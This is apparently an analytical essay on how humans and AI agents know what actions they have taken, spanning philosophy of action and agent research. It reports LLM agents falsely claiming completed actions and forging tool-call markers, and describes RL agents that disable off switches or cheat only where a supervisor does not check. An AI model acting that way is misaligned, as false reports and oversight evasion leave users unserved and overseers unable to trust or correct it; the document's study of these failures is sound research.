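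If a summary loses the evidence that an action took place, an obvious remedy is to add a note recording the action. Avi Cavale, the founder of an AI coding company, describes trying this in TechNewsWorld's *The Safety Feature That Taught an LLM to Lie*. In long sessions with heavily compressed histories, his system's model had begun to report actions it had not taken. When asked to close an issue in a project's task list, it replied, "Done — issue #377 is now closed," but it had made no tool call and the issue was still open. The same model did the job properly in a fresh session.

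Cavale's team suspected that the model could no longer distinguish what it had done from what it had only described. They changed the harness so that each summarised turn included a text marker listing the tools the model had called. After seeing many such turns, the model began to write the markers itself, without calling any tools. The harness then compressed these false markers into the history, where they looked exactly like the real ones and gave the model more examples to copy.

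The model learned this without retraining. Language models continue patterns in their context, and this context was full of turns that ended with a claim of success and a marker. Compaction had removed the real tool calls from those turns, so a new turn with no tool call fit the pattern.

This is the same problem, in memory, as when a command writes to its own feedback channel. When only the harness could write the marker, it was good evidence of a tool call. Once the model could write it too, a marker could have come from either. Cavale solved this by relying on the harness's separate record of tool calls, which the model cannot write.

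His account is plausible, but he is a founder describing his own product, and he gives no counts. The false reports began before the team added the markers, so it's unclear whether the markers made the reports more frequent or only more convincing.

### What researchers have measured

Little research measures how often compaction makes an agent wrong about which steps it has completed. Most studies measure whether the agent finishes its task, or which details disappear. Chen and colleagues attribute about 90% of the compaction failures in their coding and web-browsing tests to omissions, with invented or altered information involved in the rest. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) tested four leading models on three long benchmarks and found that no alternative consistently beat letting the model write its own summary. But when it tracked three rules through repeated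 compactions, about one was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. An agent can therefore do well on a benchmark while losing information that the benchmark doesn't test.

The best evidence concerns repetition. In *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) paused agents at 590 compactions in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. They let the agents continue from the same point with either their recent history intact or a summary in its place. With the summary, agents made about 11 more failed calls per 100 on their first action and repeated more earlier calls over the next few actions. Many of the repeats may have been harmless lookups, but an agent that repeats a payment makes the same mistake as someone who forgets they took a pill and takes another.

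Agents given a summary of their history were also worse at recognising that they had finished. Min and colleagues sampled what an agent would do next from the point just before it had ended its task. With the tightest limit on context, it ended the task in 67% of samples when it had the full history, 45% when it had a summary, and 77% when the oldest messages were discarded. The recent calls and results, left in their original form, seem to have been a better guide to what was done than a summary of the whole task. However, the main test counted only failed and repeated calls, so it would miss an agent that wrongly believed it had completed a step and moved on.

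Min and Chen studied failures closer to that error. They traced 35 failed runs in AppWorld and found that in 29 of them the agent's mistake followed a specific entry in the summary. In 15 the summary changed the meaning of the user's request, and in five it included an invented item for the agent to deliver. In three the entry contradicted what the apps had returned. In the remaining six, the entry either carried forward an earlier choice by the agent or presented a partial result as complete, so false completion explains at most a small share of the failures. The test forced compaction after about 4,000 tokens, far earlier than the models required.

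They also report that 68% of the to-do items in the summaries had no source in the apps' output or the previous summary. Much of this may be harmless, because plans normally come from the agent and not from an app. Removing entries without a source raised the share of tasks that agents solved in all three attempts by 2 to 9 percentage points. But entries with a source were correct 92% of the time and those without one 91%, so having a source barely predicted whether an entry was correct. For example, a summary could accurately record that the payment system replied "request accepted" and still wrongly conclude that the customer has the $40.

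## Whether knowing one's own action requires perceiving it

The comparator model, Wegner and Wheatley's theory and the source-monitoring framework differ on which evidence people use to decide what they did, but all three rest on the assumption that people need some. Elizabeth Anscombe rejected this assumption in *Intention* (1957), holding that someone who acts intentionally knows what she is doing without observing it. If she is right, it is a mistake to demand that people base every belief about their own actions on feedback.

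### Knowledge without observation

Anscombe defines an intentional action as one to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for a reason for acting. If you ask a man sawing a plank why he is making such a noise, and he answers that he didn't know he was, your question no longer applies, so he isn't making the noise intentionally. He may still be sawing the plank intentionally, because one action has many descriptions and he can know it under some and not others. But it is hard to imagine him sawing intentionally without knowing that he is sawing. Kirley (2022), in *Intentional Action, Know-how, and Lucky Success*, states the thesis that, necessarily, an agent does something intentionally only if she knows that she is doing it.

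Knowledge of your own actions doesn't seem to come from watching yourself. Anscombe compares it with knowing the position of your limbs. You normally know that your knee is bent without working it out from a tingle you have learned to read as a sign of bending. Lam (2023), in *Dialectic Delicacies in Arguing for Agential Knowledge*, makes a similar point with the word "notice". You might notice that you are tapping your foot to music, but it would be odd to say you notice that you are climbing a tree to save a cat, although people watching you might well notice it.

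The comparison with limbs supports Anscombe less than it seems to. Nerves in the joints and muscles supply information about limb position whether or not anyone treats it as a sign, and people who lose that information no longer know where their limbs are. So "without observation" can mean only that you don't reason from a sensation, and your knowledge might still depend on feedback you never attend to. Lam also counts the sense of limb position as observation, which makes it a much stronger claim that people know their actions without observation.

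### The shopper and the detective

Anscombe imagines a man going round a shop with a shopping list while a detective follows him and lists what he buys. Suppose the man's basket contains margarine. If his own list says butter, he has made a mistake in what he did and should change the basket. If the detective's list says butter, the mistake is in the record and the detective should change the list. Thompson (1998), in *Intention*, an encyclopedia article on Anscombe's book, notes that philosophers now call this a difference in "direction of fit".

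Anscombe uses the example to revive the older idea of practical knowledge, which relates to an action as the shopper's list relates to the basket. If you say that you are writing your name but the pen is dry, you have made a mistake in performance rather than misread evidence, because your statement wasn't based on evidence.

However, nobody can tell from the shopper's list what is in the basket. Anscombe considers the obvious compromise, that people know their intentions without observation but have to look to find out what is actually happening. She resists it because she thinks an agent's knowledge is of what is taking place. But she also asks how a man who directs a project without seeing it can know what is being done if his orders aren't carried out. Many readers think her answer is that practical knowledge is to some extent independent of what happens. Eylem Özaltun argues that they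 misread her and that the knowledge is of what happens.

Both readings have a problem. Suppose the man is directing the building of a wall from an office 100 miles away. If his knowledge is independent of what happens, he could have it even if the builders never arrived, so it is hardly knowledge about the wall. If it is knowledge of what happens, he has it only when the builders obey him, and without a report from the site he can't tell whether he knows or only thinks he does.

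### The arm that a doctor held still

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James describes patients who had lost all feeling in a limb but could still move it. If a doctor told such a patient to close his eyes and raise his hand to his head, but held the arm still, the patient would open his eyes and be astonished that the arm had not moved. James also quotes the physician Strümpell on a boy who had no feeling except through his right eye and left ear. With his eyes shut, the boy thought he was opening and closing his hand while someone held the fingers still. When he raised an arm, it began to tremble and sink after a minute or two, but he insisted he could keep it up.

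James did not think people could feel the commands going out to their muscles. He thought that before a voluntary movement, a person has an idea of how the movement will feel, and sometimes also decides to go ahead. If the limb stays still, sensation from it normally corrects the idea. Patients who cannot feel the limb get no such correction, so "imagination has all the force of fact" and they believe they have moved. Later experiments on temporarily paralysed hands produced a similar illusion.

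Anscombe's thesis is that people who are acting intentionally know what they are doing. The patient whose arm was held was not raising it, so his case alone does not refute her.

The case becomes harder for Anscombe if the doctor sometimes lets go. Suppose he tells the blindfolded patient to raise his arm ten times and secretly holds it down on five of them, chosen at random. The patient believes every time that he is raising it. On the five free trials he is right, and he is raising it intentionally, so by Anscombe's thesis he knows that he is. But few people would call this knowledge, because he would have believed the same thing if the doctor had been holding the arm, and his belief is true only half the time.

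James quotes a report on another patient, described by a Dr Landry, that supports the same point without invented trials. With his eyes closed, this man would move a limb when asked but couldn't tell whether the movement was large or small, or whether it had happened at all. He seems to have acted intentionally without knowing it. Whether the movement happened is more than a detail, so a defender of Anscombe can't answer this case by saying that he knew he was moving and lacked only the details.

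Someone with normal feeling would notice at once if a doctor were holding their arm. So feedback seems to distinguish ordinary knowledge from the patient's lucky guesses, even if most people never consciously consult it.

### Ten carbon copies

Donald Davidson's best-known counterexample is nearly the reverse of James's, in which a patient believed an action had taken place when it hadn't. Davidson imagines writing heavily on a page, intending to make ten legible carbon copies. He doesn't know, or believe with any confidence, that he is succeeding. But if ten copies are forming, he says, he is certainly making them intentionally.

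Stathopoulos, in *Knowing Achievements*, defends Anscombe. He points out that "I am making ten copies" is like "I am winning the race", in that it is true only if the speaker ends up having done it. He calls such doings achievements. Pushing a stroller is not an achievement in this sense, and it is hard to imagine doing it intentionally without knowing. Davidson's argument therefore needs two premises:

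1. To know that you are making ten copies, you must know that you will end up having made them.
2. You can do anything that can be done intentionally without knowing that you will end up having done it.

Stathopoulos thinks we can doubt both that the writer makes ten copies intentionally and that he doesn't know he will succeed. Perhaps achievements are never intentional. A runner intentionally takes part in a race and may end up winning it. Likewise, the writer intentionally presses hard, which he knows he is doing, and may end up making ten copies. Or perhaps anyone who is making ten copies intentionally does know that he will succeed. Kneer, in *Success and Knowledge in action*, sets out an objection that would rule out this second possibility: while the action is in progress, there is not yet any fact about whether the agent will succeed, so there is nothing for him to know.

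But the writer is also uncertain about what he has already done. Halfway down the page, he doesn't know whether the first line went through legibly to the tenth sheet, though he could find out by lifting the stack. Uncertainty about whether he will finish can't explain why he doesn't know about the first line.

Another defence depends on what the writer would do about a faint copy. If he would do nothing, perhaps he isn't making ten copies intentionally. If he checks the lower sheets and presses harder when they are faint, he does know what he is doing. This is plausible, but the writer who checks knows about the lower sheets because he looked at them.

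### Knowing only that one tried

A more cautious view is that people know without observation only what they are trying to do. James's patient can know that he is trying to raise his arm, and Davidson's writer can know that he is trying to make ten copies, even if the arm doesn't move or the tenth copy doesn't come out.

Ruben, in *The Physical Action Theory of Trying*, treats James's patients as examples of "naked trying", which is trying without performing any action. His main evidence is the patient's surprise that his arm has not moved. People often intend to do things and never do them, so an intention alone would not explain the surprise, and Ruben concludes that the patient must also have tried to move his arm.

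Ruben acknowledges a gap in this argument. The patient would have been just as surprised if he had falsely believed that he had tried. Ruben thinks that beliefs about one's own trying can't be false, but he doesn't defend this in the paper. Instead he challenges doubters to explain how a rational person could make such a mistake. People with anosognosia might provide an example, if any of them claim to have made a movement they never attempted.

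Knowledge of trying would not be knowledge of a feeling, either. Ruben distinguishes trying from effort, which has a characteristic feel. If people try whenever they act, and trying had its own feel, they would notice it even when doing something easy.

The larger problem is that knowing one tried to move doesn't establish whether one moved. "I tried to raise my arm" is true whether or not the doctor held the arm down. Anscombe wanted to explain how people know what they are doing, and she argued against treating the real act as something earlier that starts the movement.

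### Adding perception or an inference

Two-factor views hold that an agent knows her own action through perception together with knowledge of her intention. Bermúdez (2018), in *First Person Awareness of Agency*, defends a similar view without using the label. He argues that people judge that they are acting because they are aware of a movement, its goal, their intention to reach the goal by moving, and their control over the movement.

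Bermúdez uses an experiment by Farrer and colleagues to show that awareness of the movement and the goal is not enough. Participants tapped two fingers alternately while watching a video of their own hand, delayed by 800 or 1,000 milliseconds. The researchers told them the video would sometimes switch to another person's hand. It never did, but participants kept changing their minds about whose hand they were watching, even though they could feel their fingers moving and knew the task. Bermúdez suggests that the delay made it hard for them to see whether their own movements were achieving the goal.

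He also argues that you can't be aware of doing something that you are not doing. If you try to email colleagues to arrange a meeting while your internet connection is down, you can be aware of pressing the keys but not of arranging the meeting. The writer can likewise be aware of pressing on the page, but has to see the tenth sheet to know that he has made a tenth copy. James's patient is aware of an intention but not of any movement, so he has no good grounds for saying that his arm moved. Both conclusions seem right, but the patient still believed that his arm had moved, so this view better explains when people are justified in believing that they acted than why they believe it.

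Sarah Paul's inferential view, published in 2009, does explain why. Suppose you intend to go for a walk after lunch. You know your intention directly, and you infer from it that you will go, since you usually do what you intend. James's patient could presumably rely on this rule for most of his life, until the doctor created an exception. The writer's doubts also make sense if his earlier copies were often illegible.

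But like any report based on intention, the inference leads to the same conclusion whether or not the action succeeds, so the writer still has to look to see which of his stacks has a blank last sheet. Anscombe's supporters can also object that anyone who knew your intentions and habits could make the same inference, so it leaves out whatever is distinctive about knowing your own actions.

### Can perception be necessary without being evidence?

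Some philosophers argue that people are entitled to believe, without evidence, that they are doing what they intend, unless they have reason to doubt it. Lam examines versions of this view by Lucy O'Brien and Yannig Luthra. Luthra starts from the idea that a rule can apply to you only if you could be warranted in believing that you are following it. For example, no rule could require your heart to be beating 80 times a minute now if you have no way of telling whether it is. Because some rules require people to act on their practical reasoning, people must be able to have a warranted belief that they are doing so.

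Lam argues that this neither proves that the entitlement exists nor explains where it comes from. He illustrates the difference between proof and explanation with a missing friend. The fact that the friend would have been in touch if he were alive may prove that he is dead, but it doesn't explain how he died.

Even if people have this entitlement, it wouldn't make their beliefs reliable. James's patient had no reason to suspect that the doctor was holding his arm the first time it happened, so he would have been entitled to the false belief that he had moved it. The entitlement doesn't help Davidson's writer either, because he has doubts from the start.

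Other defenders of Anscombe accept that perception is necessary but deny that it is the agent's evidence. They think perception enables you to do something, and you know that you are doing it because you are the one doing it. You may need a lamp to write a letter, but you don't infer from the lamplight that you are writing. Some of James's cases fit this view well. A woman with no feeling in her arms could hold her baby safely only while she looked at it. Landry's patient could touch his thumb to each finger with his eyes open, but with them closed the thumb met the finger only by chance. In these cases, sight guided the action as well as showing its result.

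This seems to be the most defensible version of Anscombe's thesis. It can explain why the blindfolded patient doesn't know what his arm is doing, since he lacks the perception that this knowledge requires. Davidson's writer is still a problem, because he seems to be marking the tenth sheet intentionally even though he can't see it. A defender would probably have to agree with Stathopoulos that pressing hard is the only thing the writer does intentionally. If perception is necessary, the patient can't know where his arm is without it, so whether it also counts as his evidence makes little difference to anyone relying on his word.

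### Doing and having done

"I am crossing the road" can be true of someone who turns back halfway, but "I have crossed the road" can't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that almost everything people do intentionally takes time, and that early on they stand in much the same position towards finishing an action as towards one they intend but have not begun. Anscombe denies that there is a sharp distinction between "I am doing it" and "I am going to do it". In both cases the speaker can still help to make the statement true. In Davidson's example of a man making carbon copies as he writes, the man can press harder if someone tells him that the lower copies are faint.

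Once he has put the pen down and handed over the stack, his intention can't change the tenth sheet. Similarly, if the shopper gets home and says "I bought butter" when the bag contains margarine, his statement is wrong as well as his shopping. He should correct the statement, just as the detective would correct the list. He could go back and buy butter, but that would not change what he bought the first time. So even if Anscombe is right that "I am buying butter" is not a report on evidence, "I bought butter" is a record of what happened and needs evidence to support it.

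You can make some statements about your past actions without checking again. Some activities, such as walking, have no end point, so anyone who is walking has already walked. If you knew at the time that you were walking, you can remember it later. But the memory is only as reliable as the original belief. Strümpell's boy could have remembered opening and closing his hand even though someone had been holding it still.

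When an action does have an end point, the agent may never see whether it was reached. Davidson gives the example of a man who writes a will to provide for his children and dies unsure whether it will work. He can know that he wrote the will, but only people who outlive him can find out whether he provided for his children.

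## What learning agents need to be told about their own actions

You can learn something about the world by watching an expert act, because the expert's choice reflects what the expert knows. Your own choice gives you no such information, since it reflects only what you already knew. A program that learns by predicting experts and then acts in their place can miss this difference. Even with a perfect record of what it did, it may wrongly treat its own actions as evidence about the world, as if an expert had chosen them.

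### Two boxes and one prize

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this mistake a self-delusion and illustrates it with two boxes. A prize is equally likely to be in either box, and the other box contains a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A sequence model, which learns to predict the next item in a series, trains on records of which box the expert opened and what was inside.

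The model works well as a predictor. Write θ for the location of the prize and a for the box that the expert opens. By Bayes' rule,

P(θ | a) = P(a | θ) P(θ) / Σ P(a | θ′) P(θ′)

where the sum runs over both possible locations. The expert opens the left box with probability 1 if the prize is there and 0 if it isn't. When the expert opens the left box, the probability that the prize is on the left is therefore (1 × 0.5) / (1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5) = 1.

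Now suppose the model has to choose a box itself. It has no information about where the prize is, so it picks the left-hand box at random. If it puts its own choice into the same formula, it again gets a probability of 1 that the prize is on the left. It would have got the same probability for the right-hand box if it had picked that one.

The mistake lies in the term P(a | θ), which describes how the expert chooses. The model's choice did not depend on where the prize was. In causal inference, do(a) marks an action that someone sets by intervening, regardless of what would normally determine it. The probability of the choice is then some q(a) that is the same for both locations, so it cancels:

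P(θ | do(a)) = q(a) P(θ) / Σ q(a) P(θ′) = P(θ) = 0.5

The agent's intention cancelled out in the refund example in the same way. Ortega and colleagues write that "one cannot learn from one's own actions, but only from their effects," so the model can still learn by looking in the box.

Opening the box would expose the delusion at once, but evidence is often weaker. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the expert is right 95% of the time and that the agent gets only a hint, which is right 80% of the time. The agent picks left and the hint points right. If the agent treats its choice as an intervention, the probability that the prize is on the left falls to 0.2. If it treats the choice as evidence, the odds that the prize is on the left are 0.95 × 0.2 to 0.05 × 0.8, or a probability of about 0.83. Picking left again and counting that as fresh evidence would raise it to about 0.99, although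 the agent has learned nothing new.

The two formulas agree if the model can see where the prize is, because there is nothing left to infer. Ortega and colleagues note that observations are often rich enough to come close to this, which limits the error. The agent also needs to know the direction of causation. If someone put the prize in whichever box the agent picked, picking the left box would show that the prize is there.

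The paper opens with an imagined fast-food chatbot that keeps insisting cheeseburgers are on the menu after the customer has corrected it. The chatbot produced that sentence because it was plausible, then treated it as evidence that cheeseburgers were on the menu. A model trained on customer-service transcripts could make a similar error. A clerk normally writes "I've sent your refund" after sending it, so the sentence is excellent evidence of a refund in the transcripts. When a model imitates the clerk, the sentence is only as reliable as whatever led the model to write it.

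This argument explains how the error can arise but doesn't establish how often it does. It applies most directly to pure imitation. In standard reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, its actions are not part of the model it updates, so it uses the correct formula automatically. Ortega and colleagues also show that a sequence model can learn to treat its actions as interventions if its training includes counterfactual feedback, such as what the expert would have done in the model's place.

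### When the executed action is not the chosen one

In the two-box example, the agent always opens the box it picks. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies agents whose commands may not be carried out. The paper starts from a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. The agent's policy π(a | s) is the probability that it chooses action a in state s.

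They add to this a function P_A(a | π, s), the probability that action a is executed in state s when the agent has policy π. This equals π(a | s) unless something interferes, such as a damaged motor or a supervisor that blocks dangerous moves. They call the result a modified-action Markov decision process. *Discovering Agents* (2022), a later paper on causal models of agents, represents the decision and the possibly overridden action as separate variables, which makes clear that an agent has to decide before it can find out whether an override took place.

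How an agent responds to overrides depends on its learning rule. Many rules estimate Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after executing a in s. After each step, the rule called Q-learning moves this estimate towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state, γ discounts later rewards and the maximum is over the possible next actions a′. In Langlois and Everitt's version, a is the action that was really executed, which the agent observes. The agent therefore has accurate information about every execution, yet the maximum assumes that its next command will be obeyed. They prove that if it tries every action in every state often enough, it learns the policy that would be best if nothing ever modified its actions.

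In a made-up example, a robot earns 10 points for turning left and 6 for turning right, but because of damage, half of its commands to turn left do nothing and earn 0. If the robot records only the turns it executed, it finds that left turns earn 10, so it keeps commanding them and averages 5. If it records what it commanded, it finds that the command "left" earns 5 on average and learns to turn right. To learn which commands work, the robot needs to know what it commanded as well as what happened.

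Langlois and Everitt point out that designers can sometimes choose which record the agent gets. If an override depends only on what the agent would choose in its current state, designers can record the agent's command and treat the override as part of the environment. Q-learning will then take the override into account. This does not work if a supervisor inspects how the agent would behave in other states.

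One study compared Q-learning with three other learning rules in two small grid worlds. In one, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, but many of its later moves would then be random. In the other, a supervisor might stop the agent unless it first disabled its off switch.

| Learning rule | How it values the future | Drinks the whisky? | Disables the off switch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Assumes the best next action | Yes | No |
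| Virtual Sarsa | Uses a next action drawn from the policy | Yes | No |
| Empirical Sarsa | Uses the next action actually executed | No | Yes |
| Evolution strategies | Compares the total rewards of whole policies | No | Yes |

A designer would presumably want an agent that avoids the whisky and leaves the switch alone, but none of the rules produced one. Drunkenness and a supervisor's interruption both change which actions the agent executes, and each rule either allowed for both changes or ignored both.

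A third experiment shows that allowing for them can be dangerous. The agent could do a task in reality or in simulation, and in either case it could do the task properly or cheat by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. In reality, doing the task properly earned 2 points and cheating earned 3. But before a real task, the supervisor simulated the agent and, if it cheated, aborted the task with a penalty of 3 points. Agents trained by Q-learning and virtual Sarsa cheated in both reality and simulation, and were caught. Agents trained by empirical Sarsa chose the simulated task, which the supervisor didn't check, and cheated there.

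Agents trained with evolution strategies behaved properly in simulation and cheated in reality. Under the experiment's scoring, this earns 2.7 points on average, compared with 1.8 for behaving properly throughout. For each learning rule, all 100 training runs gave the same result. Langlois and Everitt argue that the agents that got caught may be preferable, because they make the flaw in the scoring obvious. If they are right, teaching an agent exactly how others modify its actions can make it both more capable and harder to supervise.

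### Agents that have to work out what they did

An agent might also manage without a record of its past actions. Active inference is a theory of how brains and artificial agents might work, in which an agent uses approximate Bayesian inference to perceive the world and to plan how to reach the states it prefers. Unlike the comparator model, many versions of the theory have no efference copy and assume that agents infer what they have done from what they observe.

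*Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) compares agents that know their past actions with agents that must infer them. An unaware agent considers every sequence of actions, π, that could fill an episode, including the part that has already passed. Write F(π) for how badly a sequence explains the observations so far, and G(π) for how badly the rest of it would serve the agent's goals. The agent then assigns each sequence a probability

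P(π) ∝ exp(−F(π) − G(π))

The researchers trained ten agents of each kind in a T-shaped maze, with three moves per episode. All the aware agents reached the goal consistently from episode 33 and all the unaware ones from episode 36, apart from occasional lapses. In a three-by-three grid with four moves per episode, both kinds first reached 100% success at almost the same time, in episodes 37 and 38. Both then became less reliable, and the unaware agents' success rate dipped further.

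The unaware agents needed much more computation, because they had to update their beliefs separately for every possible sequence of moves. With four possible moves at each step, there are 64 sequences of three moves, 256 of four and over a million of ten.

The test also made it easy for agents to infer their own actions. They always saw which square they were in, and a given move from a given square always had the same result, so an agent could tell which way it had gone by comparing its current square with the previous one. The shop's agent would have no such clue about a refund if it couldn't see the ledger.

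When the evidence is poor, the formula would also bias the agent towards believing that it had already made the moves it wanted to make. Suppose two sequences explain the observations equally well, but the past moves in one would have brought the agent closer to its goal, so that sequence's G is lower by 2. The agent will then consider that sequence e² (about 7.4) times as probable. These experiments could not reveal such a bias because the agents could always see where they were.

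### Comparing an action with doing nothing

Even an agent with a complete record of its actions has to work out which changes those actions caused. The comparator model treats any change that the forward model failed to predict as having an outside cause. Wilkins and Stathis (2023), in *Disentangling Reafferent Effects by Doing Nothing*, object that outside causes can be predictable too. They describe a two-legged robot that learned its forward model on flat ground. Gravity affected every step, so the model included the pull of gravity among the effects of the robot's own movements. They suggest that the robot would fall over on Mars, where gravity is weaker.

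They propose comparing each action with doing nothing. Write x for the current observation, X′(a) for the next observation if the agent takes action a, and ∅ for doing nothing. The effect that the agent caused is

δ(a | x) = E[X′(a) | x] − E[X′(∅) | x]

where E stands for the average over whatever chance events might occur. To estimate this, they train a neural network to predict how the observation will change after each action, including after doing nothing. Subtracting the second prediction from the first leaves the self-caused part. The network never needs labels showing which changes were the agent's own, but the agent does have to do nothing often enough for the network to learn what happens then.

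Wilkins and Stathis tried the method in three simulations. In the first, the agent pushed a cart to balance a pole, and the method correctly attributed gravity to the outside world. In the second, an Atari game, it separated the movement of the agent's chicken from that of the passing cars.

The third simulation put the agent on a rotating platform. When the agent turned one way and the platform turned the other, the two movements cancelled and the view hardly changed, but the network still estimated two opposite effects. The platform's colour helped the agent by indicating which way the platform was about to turn. The results are mostly plots and images of example cases, so it is hard to tell how often the network fails to separate the two effects.

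The average effect of an action can hide its failures. In one of their examples, an agent tries to step into a space that may be occupied. It moves one step if the space is free and stays where it is otherwise. Likewise, if 95 of every 100 refund calls succeed, the average effect of a $40 call is a $38 refund, but each customer receives either $40 or nothing. To know what happened to one customer, the agent has to observe whatever determines whether the call succeeds.

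The method also assumes that outside events would be the same whatever the agent did. Suppose a colleague refunds every customer the shop's agent ignores. The customer gets $40 whether or not the agent acts, so the formula gives an effect of zero even when the agent sent the money. It measures the difference an action made, which doesn't always show who acted. Because it uses only the next observation, it would also miss a refund that took three days to arrive.

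Separating self-caused signals from other signals doesn't always help an agent act. *Embodiment Enables Non-Predictive Ways of Coping with Self-Caused Sensory Stimuli* (2022) describes simulated agents that evolved to move towards light while their own motors interfered with their sensors. Removing the interference could make them much worse at this, because they had come to rely on it. Such an agent can perform well without being able to identify which signals it caused.

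### A comparator that nobody built in

The methods so far tell the agent what it did or give it a procedure for working it out. In *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, Wu and Xiao (2026) instead gave agents raw feedback and found that the agents learned to compare it with what they had meant to do.

Their agents worked in pairs. At the start of an episode, each agent saw its private state, one of three values, and had to remember it for ten steps. At every step, each agent had to choose one action based on its own state and another based on its partner's. It could learn the partner's state only from messages. A message was either silence or one of six tokens with no preset meaning, and sending a token carried a small penalty. Each agent was a small recurrent network, which carries information from step to step in a list of numbers called its hidden state.

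Channel noise replaced a quarter of the messages with random tokens. At the next step, each agent received an echo of its own message as the channel had delivered it. In the terms used so far, the token the agent chose was its command, the token the channel delivered was the execution, and the echo was feedback.

Wu and Xiao trained ten pairs of agents separately. Every pair learned to communicate and developed its own code. Agents chose the right action for their partner's state 91% of the time with messages and 33% of the time without them.

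The researchers trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to read particular facts from these agents' hidden state. A probe for the token the agent had intended to send had an accuracy of 1.000, but a probe for the token actually transmitted scored only 0.747. Noise replaced about a quarter of the tokens, so a probe could score about that well by always naming the intended one. The hidden state therefore recorded the intended token much more accurately than the transmitted one.

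They did register that something had gone wrong. One step after a message, when the echo had arrived, a probe detected noise with an average accuracy of 0.928. Before the echo arrived, its accuracy was 0.700, which is worse than always answering "no".

### What the controls rule out

Detecting an error matters only if it changes what the agent does. Wu and Xiao let an agent send a message at step 2, then altered the token in the agent's echo but not in the partner's copy. This raised the agent's probability of speaking at the next step by 0.231. Altering the partner's message instead had almost no effect.

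They then trained new agents with different kinds of feedback and repeated the test.

| Feedback during training | Training runs | Change in speaking after altering the agent's own token | Change after altering the partner's token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echo of the agent's own message | 10 | +0.231 | −0.001 |
| Constant silence | 10 | 0.000 | −0.003 |
| The agent's own token from another episode | 10 | 0.000 | +0.001 |
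| Both agents' tokens, in random order | 5 | +0.235 | +0.070 |

The agents trained with constant silence communicated about as well as the others but did not develop the response, so the task and the network's memory were not enough to produce it. However, silence lacks both the tokens in an echo and the information they carry about the agent's message. The response might therefore have been a habit that any agent with an extra stream of tokens would develop.

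To test this, Wu and Xiao gave agents tokens the agents had sent at the same step of a different episode. This line had the same mix of tokens and silences as a real echo but was unrelated to the current message. The agents learned to ignore it, and altering it changed their speaking by less than 0.00001. This is expected, since the line was useless, but it shows that the response depends on feedback about the agent's current message.

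The agents might also have known which messages were their own only because the designers always put the echo in the same place. In the last condition, the agents therefore received both tokens in random order with no labels. Altering an agent's own token still raised speaking by 0.235, compared with 0.070 for the partner's token. The agents must have learned to tell the tokens apart, perhaps by matching them against what they remembered intending to send, or by recognising the partner's different habits. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. The response to the partner's token suggests that the agents sometimes confused the two.

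A further test shows that the agents compared the echo with the token they intended to send, rather than the token actually sent. In one condition, the researchers forced a different token into the channel, and the echo matched that token. In another, they sent the intended token correctly and falsified only the echo. Speaking rose by 0.141 in both. If the agents had been comparing the echo with the token actually sent, they would have had nothing to react to in the first condition. Because they used the intended token instead, they could not tell a failed transmission from a faulty echo. An agent built this way would "correct" a message that had arrived safely if its feedback were wrong.

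### Why some agents noticed an error and stayed silent

When noise altered messages in the ordinary way, the ten pairs differed widely in how often they spoke again. Three did so often, five a little under 10% of the time, and two less than 2% of the time. Yet the probes found the same signs of error detection in all ten, and all ten responded to the altered echo at step 2, with responses ranging from 0.118 to 0.370. Someone watching only the messages might wrongly conclude that the two pairs that rarely spoke again had never learned to detect errors.

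The difference therefore seems to lie in how the agents responded to an error. They were penalized for speaking, and a correction was useful only briefly. Wu and Xiao measured this by altering a message for both agents and then either delivering the sender's next message or replacing it with one from another episode.

| Step at which the message was altered | Increase in speaking | Gain in the partner's accuracy from the next message |
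|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.360 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.162 | 0.079 |
| 3 | 0.026 | 0.011 |

By step 3, the partner had usually worked out the sender's state from earlier messages, so repeating it was mostly a waste. So an agent can detect an error and still have good reason to say nothing. This doesn't explain why those two pairs in particular settled on near silence. Each pair started from different random values, and several policies may have earned about the same reward.

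It is also unclear how the agents decided what to say. When the researchers forced a wrong token into the channel and the agent spoke again, it repeated the wrong token 39% of the time and sent the one it had intended 5% of the time. Without the echo, it repeated the wrong token only 2% of the time, so it was apparently copying the echo.

In a variant of the task, an agent's private state sometimes changed partway through the episode. After an altered message, these agents could have repeated their old token, copied the echo or sent the token for their new state. When these three tokens differed, the agents sent the one for the new state with an average probability of 0.9992. The analysis covers four training runs and about a fifth of the observations. Training with a changing state may have taught these agents to rely on their current state instead of the echo, but Wu and Xiao did not test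 this directly.

These tiny networks exchanged seven possible signals for ten steps, so they reveal little about how a large language model handles tool results. But they do show that an agent can learn to check its feedback against its intention without a built-in comparator or a label marking its own messages. The agent had a feedback line that depended on what was really sent and a reward that made it useful to notice when a message had gone wrong, both of which a designer would have to supply.

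## Why language-model agents report actions that did not happen

Unlike Wu and Xiao's agents, which received an echo of each message, a language-model agent may write its report before any result arrives, or receive an unusable result. It may also report success despite clear evidence that it failed. Researchers have studied these faults separately, and their causes seem to differ.

### Answering before the tool runs

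In the refund example, the harness pauses the model after each call until the result arrives. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, tested 13 models in a harness that did not pause them. The models worked with simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. To use a tool, a model wrote a line of ordinary text labelled as an action. Once it had the result, it could write another line labelled as its final answer. If a model wrote both lines at once, the harness accepted the final answer and ended the episode without running the action.

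In such a harness, the shop's agent could write a correct call to refund $40 and then immediately write "I've refunded your $40." The customer would see this message but would not receive the refund.

In one set of runs, Gurram found 469 in which a commercial model used no tool. In 462 of them, the model wrote an action and a final answer together. No tool result existed yet, so any result in the answer was a guess at what the tool would return. A model classified 272 of the 469 answers as asserting a result or a completed action. The others included placeholders, refusals and statements of planned actions.

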